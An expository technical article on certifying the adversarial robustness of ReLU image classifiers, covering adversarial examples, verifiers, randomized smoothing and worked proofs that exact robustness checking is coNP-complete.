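# Certifying the adversarial robustness of ReLU networks: the problem, its complexity and the tools

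## ReLU networks, adversarial examples and the robustness question

Robustness certification means proving that small changes to a neural network's input cannot change its decision. A network that classifies ordinary photographs very accurately can still mislabel a picture that no person could tell apart from one it labels correctly. Testing a sample of nearby pictures does not rule this out, because there are far too many to test them all. A robustness certificate is a proof, normally found by a program, that the network assigns the same class to every input within a stated distance of a given input.

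The field combines machine learning with formal verification, which computer scientists developed to prove properties of chips and software. Anyone seeking a certificate has the whole network, with every weight fixed, so its robustness is a purely mathematical question that needs no further data.

The robustness question is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, the kind that verification research has studied most. Roughly, this means that no known method settles every instance quickly, though programs do settle many. It is probably harder still to decide whether a network contains a backdoor, a fixed pattern that forces a chosen class on every input carrying it. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) places this problem one level higher in the standard ranking of hard problems, at least when the pattern comes from a finite set of values.

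### What a ReLU network computes

A feedforward network is a layered graph. The input layer holds the numbers x₁, …, xₙ, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. Every node in a later layer computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant called its bias, and applies an activation function. In a ReLU network the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which certification then treats as constants.

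The last layer has one node per class, and the node's value is the score of that class. The network's decision is the class with the highest score. If several classes tie for the highest score, Wurm assigns the input to the one with the smallest index, so that every input has exactly one class. Wurm also applies ReLU at the output nodes, which keeps the scores from going negative, whereas Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, leave the last layer linear. This difference hardly matters for robustness, because within a bounded region, adding one large constant to all the scores keeps them positive and preserves their order.

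Exact reasoning about a ReLU network is possible because ReLU has only two straight pieces. A neuron is "on" when its weighted sum is positive and "off" otherwise. The activation pattern records which neurons are on, and once it is fixed, every score is a linear function of the input. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many to check one by one. Over a small region of inputs, though, many neurons never switch. Weng and colleagues therefore sort neurons into those that are always on over the region, those that are always off, and those that can be either. Nearly all the computation goes into handling the last group, called unstable neurons.

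### Adversarial examples

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration. A network labels a picture of a panda correctly, then gives a wrong label to a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. The second picture is an adversarial example, a term that comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean length, such that the network gave x + r the label l and every pixel stayed in its legal range. They called the exact solution hard to compute, so they used an approximate search. On every network they studied, and for each image they tried, the search found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

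One of their comparisons shows why random testing is a poor substitute for proof. They trained a small network with two hidden layers of smooth sigmoid nodes (rather than ReLUs) on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise nearly twice as large (0.1) caused no errors. The adversarial inputs are close to the original images, but they occupy so little of the surrounding space that random sampling will not find them.

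Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. In a weighted sum over n inputs whose weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. The shift grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and a step of 0.1, the sum shifts by 3.92. The same reasoning yields the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs little computation. It computes how the training loss changes with each pixel, then moves each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.25, this raised the error rate of a simple MNIST classifier to 99.9%. On a network that classifies photographs, a step the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image changed the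 label of a panda.

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network on such examples, and its error rate under the attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That is a large improvement, but it was measured against only one attack. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, list a string of published defences that later researchers broke, often with small changes to existing attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call this pattern a cat-and-mouse game and give it as the reason for wanting guarantees.

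### Stating the query

A robustness guarantee needs a definition of "close", and the two most common distances are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the inputs within ℓ∞ distance ε of an image form a box in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length, and the inputs within a given ℓ2 distance form a round ball. An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined change across all pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a limit of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, a hundred pixels by 25 levels each, or a thousand by 8 each. Exact verification usually uses the box because linear inequalities describe it exactly.

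Write N_i(x) for the score of class i on input x. Fix a centre x̄, a distance ε, and let c be the class that the network gives to x̄. The robustness query is whether the following holds:

for every x with d(x, x̄) ≤ ε, the class of x is c.

An input x that breaks the condition is a counterexample, which is an adversarial example under another name.

Programs usually work with an equivalent statement about numbers. The margin against a rival class k is N_c(x) − N_k(x), the lead of the original class over that rival. The network is robust at x̄ when the margin stays positive against every rival throughout the region, or in other words when

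min over x with d(x, x̄) ≤ ε, and over k ≠ c, of N_c(x) − N_k(x) > 0.

With ten classes, there are nine minimisation problems, one for each rival class, and the smallest of the nine results determines the answer to the query. This restatement is useful because any positive lower bound on that minimum proves robustness, without the need to compute the minimum exactly.

The two statements can disagree when the smallest margin is exactly zero, because the result then depends on how ties are handled. Under the smallest-index rule, a tie between c and a rival violates robustness only if the rival has the lower index. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, count an input as an adversarial example only if a rival scores strictly higher, so a tie never violates robustness. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*,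 likewise accepts ties when he translates the query into linear constraints. The choice of tie rule usually changes the answer at only one exact distance. The exception is networks with ReLU at the output, where all the scores can be zero over a whole region and the tie rule alone then decides the class there.

A second choice is how to treat centres that the network misclassifies. Marro and Lombardi compare each nearby input with the network's own class for the centre, so a cat classified as a dog counts as robust if the whole neighbourhood is also classified as dog. Tjeng and colleagues compare with the true label, so the same cat fails at every distance, including zero. Both definitions are reasonable, but it seems cleaner to define the query in terms of the network alone, as the formula above does, and consider correctness later, when scoring a whole test set.

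Tjeng and colleagues also restrict the region to valid inputs, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. A proof without this restriction still holds, because the larger region contains the smaller one, but a counterexample found without it may not be a valid image.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and two classes:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
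- y₁ = 2.5
- y₂ = h₁ + h₂

The node y₁ has only a bias and no incoming connections. At the centre (0, 0), both hidden nodes are zero, so y₂ = 0, the class is 1 and the margin is 2.5. How far can the input move, in ℓ∞ distance, before the class changes?

For any two numbers a and b, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) equals the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. Putting in a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ gives

y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 2x₁).

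If neither coordinate exceeds ε in absolute value, none of the four terms exceeds 2ε. The point (ε, 0) reaches that value, with both hidden nodes equal to ε. So the largest possible y₂ is 2ε, and the smallest possible margin is 2.5 − 2ε. This margin reaches zero at ε = 1.25, which is the exact radius.

At distance 1.25 there is a tie along the entire right-hand edge of the box, where x₁ = 1.25. The tie goes to class 1 because it has the smaller index, so the query still holds. It fails at every larger distance. For example, at (1.26, 0) the second score is 2.52.

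The ℓ2 radius is also 1.25. The disc of radius ε lies inside the box, so y₂ cannot exceed 2ε there either, and it reaches 2ε at (ε, 0), which is on the disc. The two radii happen to be equal for this network. If we delete h₂, so that y₂ = h₁, the shortest ℓ2 path to a different class is along the diagonal. The ℓ∞ radius is still 1.25, but the ℓ2 radius grows to 2.5/√2, about 1.77.

### Attacks, certificates and verifiers

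Without the algebra, an attack could still find the counterexample (1.5, 0), where y₂ = 3. This shows that the exact radius is below 1.5, and anyone can check it by running the network once. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the radius, but a failed attack gives no bound. For example, a gradient-based attack that starts at (−1, 0) would stop there whatever the radius was, because both hidden nodes are off and the second score is flat around that point.

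Every proof method yields a certified radius, a distance up to which it has shown that the class does not change. If the proof is correct, the certified radius is a lower bound on the exact radius, but it can be much smaller. For the two-input network, a crude calculation that lets h₁ and h₂ each reach 2ε, although they cannot both do so at once, certifies a radius of only 0.625. A small certified radius therefore does not show by itself whether the network or the proof is weak.

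Weng and colleagues describe how to approach the exact radius by binary search, testing at each step whether a counterexample exists within a given distance. This requires a method that can both find a counterexample when there is one and prove that there is none otherwise. Marro and Lombardi call an attack exact if it succeeds whenever a counterexample exists, and heuristic otherwise. When an exact attack fails, this certifies that there is no counterexample within the distance tested. Heuristic attacks can still give close estimates. In Marro and Lombardi's experiments on small networks, a pool of seven heuristic attacks overestimated the true distance to the nearest counterexample by between 2% and 5% on average. But nobody knows beforehand whether they will do badly on a new network, and a proof has to cover the cases where they do.

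A verifier is a program that takes a network and a query and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query instead of returning "unknown". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier that returns "violated" should also return the counterexample, so that users can check the result without trusting the program.

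As Tjeng and colleagues put it, a complete verifier works with the exact set of outputs that the region can produce, while an incomplete verifier works with a larger, simpler set that contains it, called a relaxation. If the relaxation includes no output with the wrong class, the query holds. If it does include one, that output may be real or an artefact of the simplification, so the verifier has to return "unknown". In practice, people run verifiers with a time limit, and a complete verifier that runs out of time also returns "unknown", though its user has the option of waiting longer.

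Certified accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that the class stays constant up to distance ε. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) describes this figure as a lower bound on the classifier's true robustness. Attacks give an upper bound, which is the fraction of inputs that are classified correctly and on which no attack has succeeded. Most published results leave a gap between the two bounds. Tjeng and colleagues closed it for one MNIST network at ℓ∞ distance 0.1. Their verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none, so the network's robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%, assuming the software is correct.

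### Global robustness, Lipschitz bounds and smoothing

Several other guarantees go by similar names, and a reader who mixes them up will overrate some of them.

Global robustness requires every input to have a neighbourhood of radius ε with a single class. Any two inputs can be joined by a chain of steps shorter than ε. If no step changes the class, both ends have the same class, so the network assigns every input the same class. Wurm notes an exception in a 2024 paper. A network can avoid this result if ties count for either class and the classes are separated by a strip in which they tie exactly, but he considers ordinary training unlikely to produce such functions. Robustness certificates are therefore local. Each holds around a particular input, so even a network with certificates for ten thousand test images has none for a new image until someone runs the verifier on it.

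A Lipschitz bound L limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance, so a centre with margin m is robust up to distance m/L. On the two-input network, the best possible bound in ℓ∞ distance is L = 2 and the margin is 2.5, which gives the exact radius of 1.25. Finding the best L for a large network is intractable. Multiplying separate bounds for each layer is easier to compute, but on the two-input network it gives L = 4 and a radius of only 0.625. Weng and colleagues found that for deep networks such products certify radii close to zero. A network can also be robust even when its best L is large. Adding 1000(h₁ + h₂) to the score y₁ makes the two-input network assign every input to class 1, although its scores then change very steeply.

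Randomised smoothing needs more care, because its certificates are about a different classifier. Start with any base classifier f. To classify x, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate, many times over, and take the class that f returns most often. Call the resulting classifier g. Cohen and colleagues proved that if f returns the top class on the noisy copies with probability p_A, and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g keeps its class within the ℓ2 radius

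R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof looks for the worst base classifier consistent with the observed probabilities. This turns out to be one that splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, and for a flat boundary one can calculate exactly how far the attack must go. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be as large as anyone likes.

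The two-input network shows the difference between f and g. With σ = 1, f returns class 1 on about 87% of noisy copies of (0, 0), which gives g a certified radius of about 1.11. At (1.2, 0), f still returns class 1, but g returns class 2 because slightly more than half of the noisy copies of that point land in class 2. In this case 1.11 also happens to be a valid radius for f, but it is easy to build a network where the smoothed radius is not. If f has a tiny region of the wrong class at distance 0.01 from the centre, the noise almost never hits it, so p_A is close to 1 and the smoothed radius is large, while the radius of f is at most 0.01.

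The guarantee is also probabilistic. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy samples per image and used a conservative lower bound. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius at which g is not robust, and it abstains when the samples do not clearly identify the top class. But it works on networks that were then too large for exact methods. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, their best smoothed classifier for ℓ2 radius 0.5 reached a certified accuracy of 49%, with 67% accuracy on unmodified images. At radius 3.0 the best certified accuracy was 12%. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, classifies verification approaches first as complete or incomplete and then as deterministic or probabilistic, and reports that no approach was yet both complete and probabilistic.

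Radii measured in different distances are not directly comparable either. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. If all of them change by the same amount, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of about 0.0013 each, a third of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. An ℓ2 certificate of that size is meaningful against changes to a few pixels but guarantees almost nothing against small changes to all of them.

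### Where the definition gives odd answers

A network that ignores its input and always returns class 1 is perfectly robust but useless. Its exact radius is infinite at every centre, and a verifier will prove this instantly. Certified accuracy also requires predictions to be correct, so this network scores only 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Robustness and accuracy also trade off in real training. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* reports that the best accuracy from training methods that aim for certificates was typically half that of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

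The region can also be too large. A robustness query assumes that every point within ε of the centre should have the same class, and verification does not check this assumption. For the two-input network, if the true class boundary ran through x₁ = 1, the certificate at distance 1.25 would prove that the network misclassifies part of the region.

With MNIST pixels scaled between 0 and 1, no classifier can be correct and robust on both a 3 and a 7 once the ℓ∞ distance reaches 0.5. Every pixel of every image is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the regions around both digits contain the same uniformly grey square, which can have only one class. Certified accuracy at this distance therefore cannot exceed the share of the most common digit. Goodfellow and colleagues were aware of this limit. They justified ε = 0.25 on MNIST by noting that each pixel records little more than ink or no ink, so a classifier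 should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

Real data can have the same problem at smaller distances, wherever two classes overlap and no classifier could always be right. Statisticians call this unavoidable error the Bayes error, and the 2024 paper just mentioned argues that it limits certified accuracy. If certified accuracy falls short of that limit, the network or the verifier is at fault, but accuracy above the limit can't be certified because the robustness property would be false for some of the inputs.

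A region can also leave out images that look the same to a person, and adjusting ε does not fix this. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is imperceptible, but it changes many pixel values so much that the shifted picture lies far outside any reasonable box, and the certificate does not cover it. Marro and Lombardi concede that the definition simplifies human perception but defend it as adequate for small enough ε. That seems right for failures, since the class clearly should not change within a small box and a network that fails there is certainly at fault. Passing is weaker evidence that a network is robust, because the box excludes changes such as the one-pixel shift.

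### The complexity classes involved

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows, in the worst case, with the length of the question.

Linear programming is computationally easy. Known algorithms can decide in polynomial time whether a list of linear inequalities in real unknowns has a common solution. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the list.

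3-SAT looks similar but is apparently far harder. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as (a or b or not c), each joining three variables or negated variables by "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, and nobody knows a method that avoids exponential work on the worst formulas. But checking whether a given assignment satisfies the formula is quick. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs of this kind, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers have them. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" belongs to coNP, because one satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no.

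A question is complete for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and every other question in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and unsatisfiability is coNP-complete. A fast method for one complete question would give a fast method for the whole class, which is why most researchers expect none to be found. Whether a counterexample exists is a question in NP, and whether the network gives every nearby input the same label is a question in coNP.

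An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from a chosen class in a single step. Marro and Lombardi define the class Σ₂ᵖ as the questions that become solvable in NP time with an oracle for NP. An oracle for coNP would work equally well, since one can flip its answers. These questions have the form "is there a choice such that, for all replies, a condition holds?", and an algorithm can solve them by guessing the choice and then checking all the replies with one oracle call. Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP, and the standard conjecture is that it is strictly larger than either. The backdoor question has this form, where the choice is a trigger, the replies are all the inputs that could carry it, and the condition is that the network assigns each of them to the attacker's class.

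## Why exact certification is coNP-complete

Proving that the robustness question is coNP-complete takes two arguments. The membership argument shows that every failed robustness query has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The hardness argument shows how to translate any question in coNP into a robustness query. Both arguments are short for ReLU networks and ℓ∞ boxes, although the first attempt at a proof of this kind had a mistake in both parts.

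### Membership: checking that a query fails

The natural proof that a query fails is a counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an exact verifier of that name, used such counterexamples to place a slightly more general problem in NP. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified a gap in this argument. Inputs are real numbers, so a counterexample could in principle have too many digits to write down in polynomial time, and *Reluplex* gave no bound on the number of digits.

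Sälzer and Lange guess the activation pattern instead of the input. The pattern has one bit per ReLU neuron, so it is always short. For a robustness query, the guess also names a rival class k. With a fixed pattern the network is linear, and a linear program can search all the inputs that produce the pattern. Write z_v for the weighted sum that enters node v, and y_v for the node's output. The constraints are:

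- x̄_i − ε ≤ x_i ≤ x̄_i + ε for every input coordinate i
- z_v equals the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus the bias, for every node v
- z_v ≥ 0 and y_v = z_v, if v is on
- z_v ≤ 0 and y_v = 0, if v is off

The program maximises N_k(x) − N_c(x), the rival's lead over the original class. If the maximum is positive, the query fails and the maximising input is a counterexample. If the maximum is zero, the two classes tie, and the tie rule determines whether the query fails. A node with z_v = 0 satisfies both the "on" and the "off" constraints, but its output is zero either way.

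Every counterexample has an activation pattern, so the query fails exactly when at least one guessed pattern leads to a linear program that yields a counterexample. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore in NP, and the robustness query is in coNP.

For the two-input network from earlier, with centre (0, 0) and ε = 1.5, "both hidden nodes on, rival class 2" is a short proof that the query fails. Under that pattern y₂ = 2x₁, and the program maximises 2x₁ − 2.5 over the part of the box where x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both non-negative. The maximum is 0.5, for instance at (1.5, 0), so the query fails. At ε = 1.2 the query holds, but proving it this way requires the maxima for all four patterns, which are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −2.5.

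The linear program also fills the gap in the proof by Katz and colleagues. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. Sälzer and Lange could therefore show that every positive instance has a witness of polynomial length, which confirmed Katz and colleagues' conclusion.

### Sontag's theorem

A much older theorem contains this half of the proof. In *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985), Sontag studied statements about real numbers that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", preceded by the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". Each alternation between the two kinds of quantifier moves the problem of deciding whether such a statement is true up one level in the polynomial hierarchy, which has NP and coNP on its first level and Σ₂ᵖ on its second. Deciding statements that use only "for all" is coNP-complete.

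A robustness query is a statement of this kind. It asserts that, for all inputs x and all node values, if x lies in the box and the node values are the ones that the network computes on x, then class c wins. Each ReLU adds the condition

(z_v ≤ 0 and y_v = 0) or (z_v ≥ 0 and y_v = z_v),

so the length of the whole statement is proportional to the size of the network. The node values are extra unknowns, but the input determines them, so they can share its "for all" and cause no alternation. Wurm remarks that verification researchers have been proving the simplest case of Sontag's theorem again and again, each time by guessing a pattern and solving a linear program.

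This argument works only if the weights are constants. If the question is instead whether some small fault in the stored weights could make the network misbehave, the weights are unknowns too, every node multiplies two unknowns, and Sontag's theorem no longer applies. Wurm shows that this question is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks with no ReLUs.

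### Hardness: a network that counts true clauses

To prove coNP-hardness, we need a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT formulas to robustness queries. Given a formula with n variables and m clauses, it must produce a network that is robust exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. In Wurm's 2026 paper, the network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a single output M that counts the true clauses.

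The first hidden layer computes a value for each literal, meaning each variable and each negated variable. For a variable a with input x_a, set

- t_a = 2·ReLU(x_a − ½) − 2·ReLU(x_a − 1), the value of "a"
- f_a = 2·ReLU(½ − x_a) − 2·ReLU(−x_a), the value of "not a"

As x_a increases, t_a stays at 0 until x_a = ½, then rises linearly to 1 at x_a = 1 and stays there. Its mirror image, f_a, is 1 when x_a is 0 or less, then falls linearly to 0 at x_a = ½ and stays there. Both values lie between 0 and 1 for every real input, and at most one is positive.

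The second hidden layer handles the clauses. For a clause C, let s_C be the sum of the values of its three literals. The clause's value is

ReLU(s_C) − ReLU(s_C − 1),

which equals s_C up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything larger. The output node then adds up the clause values to give M.

The subtractions take place inside the weighted sums of the next layer, so every node is an ordinary ReLU. The network has four nodes for each of the n variables, two for each of the m clauses and one output node, or 4n + 2m + 1 in total. A program can construct it in time proportional to the length of the formula.

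If every input is 0 or 1, M equals the number of true clauses. A true literal has value 1 and a false one has value 0, so a clause with at least one true literal has a sum of at least 1, which the clamp caps at 1. If no literal is true, the sum is 0.

### Why fractional inputs do not help

The network also accepts inputs such as (0.8, 0.3), which don't correspond to any true-or-false assignment. If one of these could score higher than every such assignment, a counterexample might exist even though the formula is unsatisfiable, and the translation would be wrong.

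Simpler constructions do fail in this way. Suppose that "a" had the value x_a and "not a" had the value 1 − x_a, and take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or not b).

Each of the four assignments makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. But at the input (½, ½) every literal would have the value ½, so the literals in each clause would add up to 1, and the network would count all four clauses as true.

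Katz and colleagues tried to deal with the problem by adding a small subnetwork to each input x to force it close to 0 or 1. The subnetwork computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), where ε is a small constant. They claimed that for x between 0 and 1, the result lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that the result is also zero for every x between ε and 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, an input of 0.2 gives ReLU(−0.1) + ReLU(−0.7) = 0 and passes the test. Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had also repaired this part of the proof in a longer version of their article, but Sälzer and Lange report that the longer version still has the gap in the membership argument.

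The replacement works for Sälzer and Lange's problem because its specifications can require extra outputs to be exactly zero. A robustness query only compares scores within a region, so it cannot include that requirement. Wurm's network does not need it, because a fractional input never scores higher than the assignment it rounds to.

To see this, round each coordinate above ½ to 1 and every other coordinate to 0, and consider a clause that is false after rounding. All its literals are false. If one of them is "a", then x_a rounded to 0, so x_a ≤ ½ and t_a = 0. If one of them is "not a", then x_a rounded to 1, so x_a > ½ and f_a = 0. The clause's sum is therefore 0, and it adds nothing to M. Each clause that is true after rounding adds at most 1. Hence, for every real input x,

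M(x) ≤ the number of clauses that are true after rounding x.

The maximum of M over all real inputs is therefore the largest number of clauses that any assignment makes true.

The bound relies on "a" and "not a" both having the value 0 at ½. If every coordinate is ½, then M = 0 whatever the formula. This gives the robustness problem a centre whose class is known in advance, but it causes difficulties when Wurm uses the network to study backdoor triggers.

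### From counting clauses to a robustness query

A robustness query needs at least two classes. Class 1 has the score M, and class 2 has the constant score m − ½, which comes from a node with a bias and no incoming connections. Wurm uses this pair of outputs in his proof about backdoors. The region is centred at (½, …, ½) with ℓ∞ radius ½, as in Marro and Lombardi's hardness proof, so it is the box in which every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Its 2ⁿ corners are the 2ⁿ assignments.

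At the centre M = 0, while the constant is at least ½, so the centre belongs to class 2. There are now two cases:

- If the formula is satisfiable, some corner of the box makes all m clauses true. There M = m, which beats m − ½, so that corner is a counterexample.
- If the formula is unsatisfiable, every input rounds to an assignment with at most m − 1 true clauses. Then M ≤ m − 1 throughout the box, class 2 always wins, and the network is robust.

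The smallest margin is −½ in the first case and at least ½ in the second, so the rule for ties doesn't affect the answer. A verifier that decided every robustness query in polynomial time could therefore be used to decide 3-SAT in polynomial time.

Any counterexample x also gives a satisfying assignment, even if x is not a corner. If M(x) > m − ½, rounding x produces an assignment that makes all m clauses true. A complete verifier for ReLU networks can therefore solve 3-SAT, and formulas with known answers can be used to test verifiers.

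The problem remains hard at radii much smaller than ½, such as those used for images. If the first layer replaces each x_a with ½ + 500(x_a − ½), the same argument works at radius 0.001. Because the bound on M holds for all real inputs, any region around the centre that contains all the corners gives the same answer. The ℓ2 ball of radius n/2 is one such region, so ℓ2 queries are coNP-hard as well.

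### Four clauses, worked through

The unsatisfiable formula above has two variables and four clauses, so its counting network has 8 + 8 + 1 = 17 nodes, plus one for the constant score of 3.5. Its clauses have two literals each instead of three, which only shortens the sums. The table gives the value of each clause at six inputs.

| Input (a, b) | a or b | not a or b | a or not b | not a or not b | M |
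|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 |
| (½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (0.8, 0.3), "a" is 0.6, "not b" is 0.4, and the other two literals are 0. This input rounds to the corner (1, 0), where the count is 3, and its own score is lower. Since M never exceeds 3 and the constant is 3.5, the network is robust.

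Without the clamp on the clauses, "a or b" would contribute 2 at the corner (1, 1), because both its literals are true. The total would be 4, which exceeds 3.5, so the extra true literal would make up for the false clause.

Without the last clause, the network has 15 counting nodes and the constant becomes 2.5. At (1, 1) all three remaining clauses are true, so M = 3 and the network predicts class 1. The query therefore fails, with (1, 1) as a counterexample. On the diagonal from the centre to that corner, the count at (½ + t, ½ + t) is 1 + 4t for t between ¼ and ½, which reaches 2.5 at t = 0.375. No input in the box reaches 2.5 at a smaller distance, so the exact radius is 0.375, whereas it was infinite with the fourth clause.

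Some of the neurons are stable, which helps a verifier somewhat. Inside the box, ReLU(x_a − 1) and ReLU(−x_a) are always off, while ReLU(s_C) and the output node never receive a negative sum and so pass their inputs through unchanged. All of the formula's difficulty comes from the unstable neurons, two for each variable and one for each clause, which make up 8 of the 17 nodes in the four-clause network.

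### From linear properties to robustness

Both Katz and colleagues and Sälzer and Lange studied reachability, the problem of deciding whether some input satisfies one list of linear inequalities while the network's output satisfies another. Searching for a counterexample in a box is a special case, in which the first list defines the box and the second is the condition that the rival class wins. A special case can be easier than the general problem, so the hardness of reachability did not settle whether certifying robustness is hard. Sälzer and Lange showed that reachability stays hard for very simple networks, including those with a single hidden layer.

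Marro and Lombardi proved the result for attacks within a ball in 2023. Their classifier outputs class 1 if the input differs from the centre and the formula is true after rounding, and class 0 otherwise. This function jumps abruptly between 0 and 1, whereas a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions. They get round this by assuming that inputs have fixed precision, so that two different inputs are always at least some distance μ apart. Then

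(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − μ)) / μ

is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for every positive x that can actually occur. Fixed precision also makes membership easy, because every possible counterexample has the same number of bits. The result covers every ℓp distance, including ℓ2, where the distance condition is quadratic and the linear program above no longer applies.

The assumption that inputs have fixed precision is realistic, since image files and floating-point numbers do. But the network built under this assumption contains weights of size 1/μ, which grow as the precision gets finer. Wurm's clause-counting network gives hardness for real-valued inputs with no connection weight larger than 2, so it seems to better explain where the difficulty comes from.

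Wurm showed in a 2024 paper that checking three related properties of ReLU networks is coNP-complete under ℓ∞ distance, as is the ordinary robustness query. Standard robustness requires that no score moves by more than δ when the input moves by at most ε. Lipschitz robustness requires that the scores change by at most L times the input's distance from the centre. Network equivalence requires that two networks compute the same function.

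Most of the proofs translate one property into another. For example, we can turn a question about standard robustness into a robustness query by building a network that runs one copy of the original on x and another on the fixed centre. Its outputs are the differences between the two sets of scores, in both directions, and the constant δ. The constant remains the largest output exactly when no score has moved by more than δ. For equivalence, the outputs are the differences between the two networks' outputs and the constant 0, and the query has an infinite radius.

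The printed argument for Lipschitz robustness has a gap, as the four-clause formula shows. Wurm uses an earlier version of the clause-counting network and tests whether the count can rise from the centre by more than 2m − 1 per unit of distance. He assumes that the count grows linearly all the way to the corners, but the clamps on the clauses prevent this. At (0.75, 0.75), a distance of ¼ from the centre, the count is 2. The slope is therefore 8, above the permitted 2m − 1 = 7, although the formula is unsatisfiable. Replacing M with ReLU(M − (m − 1)), a device from Wurm's 2026 paper, repairs the proof. The new function is zero everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable, and otherwise rises from 0 at the centre to 1 at some corner, so testing it with L = 1 gives the right answer in both cases.

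### "NP-complete" and "coNP-complete"

Papers on verification use both "NP-complete" and "coNP-complete", often for what looks like the same problem. Katz and colleagues call the verification of simple properties NP-complete, while Wurm calls robustness coNP-complete. The labels differ because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether there is none is coNP-complete. Marro and Lombardi state their theorem for attacks and then note the coNP-completeness of robustness as a consequence.

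A program that decides whether a counterexample exists also decides whether the query holds, so the difference matters only to someone who wants evidence as well as an answer. A failed query always has short evidence: the counterexample or its activation pattern. If every query that holds also had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists do not believe. So there are probably robust networks whose robustness has no short proof of any kind.

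The word "certificate" also causes confusion. In complexity theory it means short evidence for an answer, so in Wurm's 2024 paper, a certificate for a robustness problem is the pattern that proves the network is *not* robust. In the rest of the field, a robustness certificate is a proof that the network is robust.

### What the theorem implies about a trained network

Because coNP-completeness is about the worst case, it does not follow that any particular query is hard, even on a very large network.

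The networks in the hardness proofs are also artificial. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without considering how likely these are to arise in natural settings. They still expect the difficulty to matter in practice, because neural networks can learn functions as complicated as Boolean formulas. That seems plausible, but a network that can represent a hard formula won't necessarily learn one when trained on photographs. An average-case theorem would be more informative, but Marro and Lombardi say such proofs remain very difficult except in special cases.

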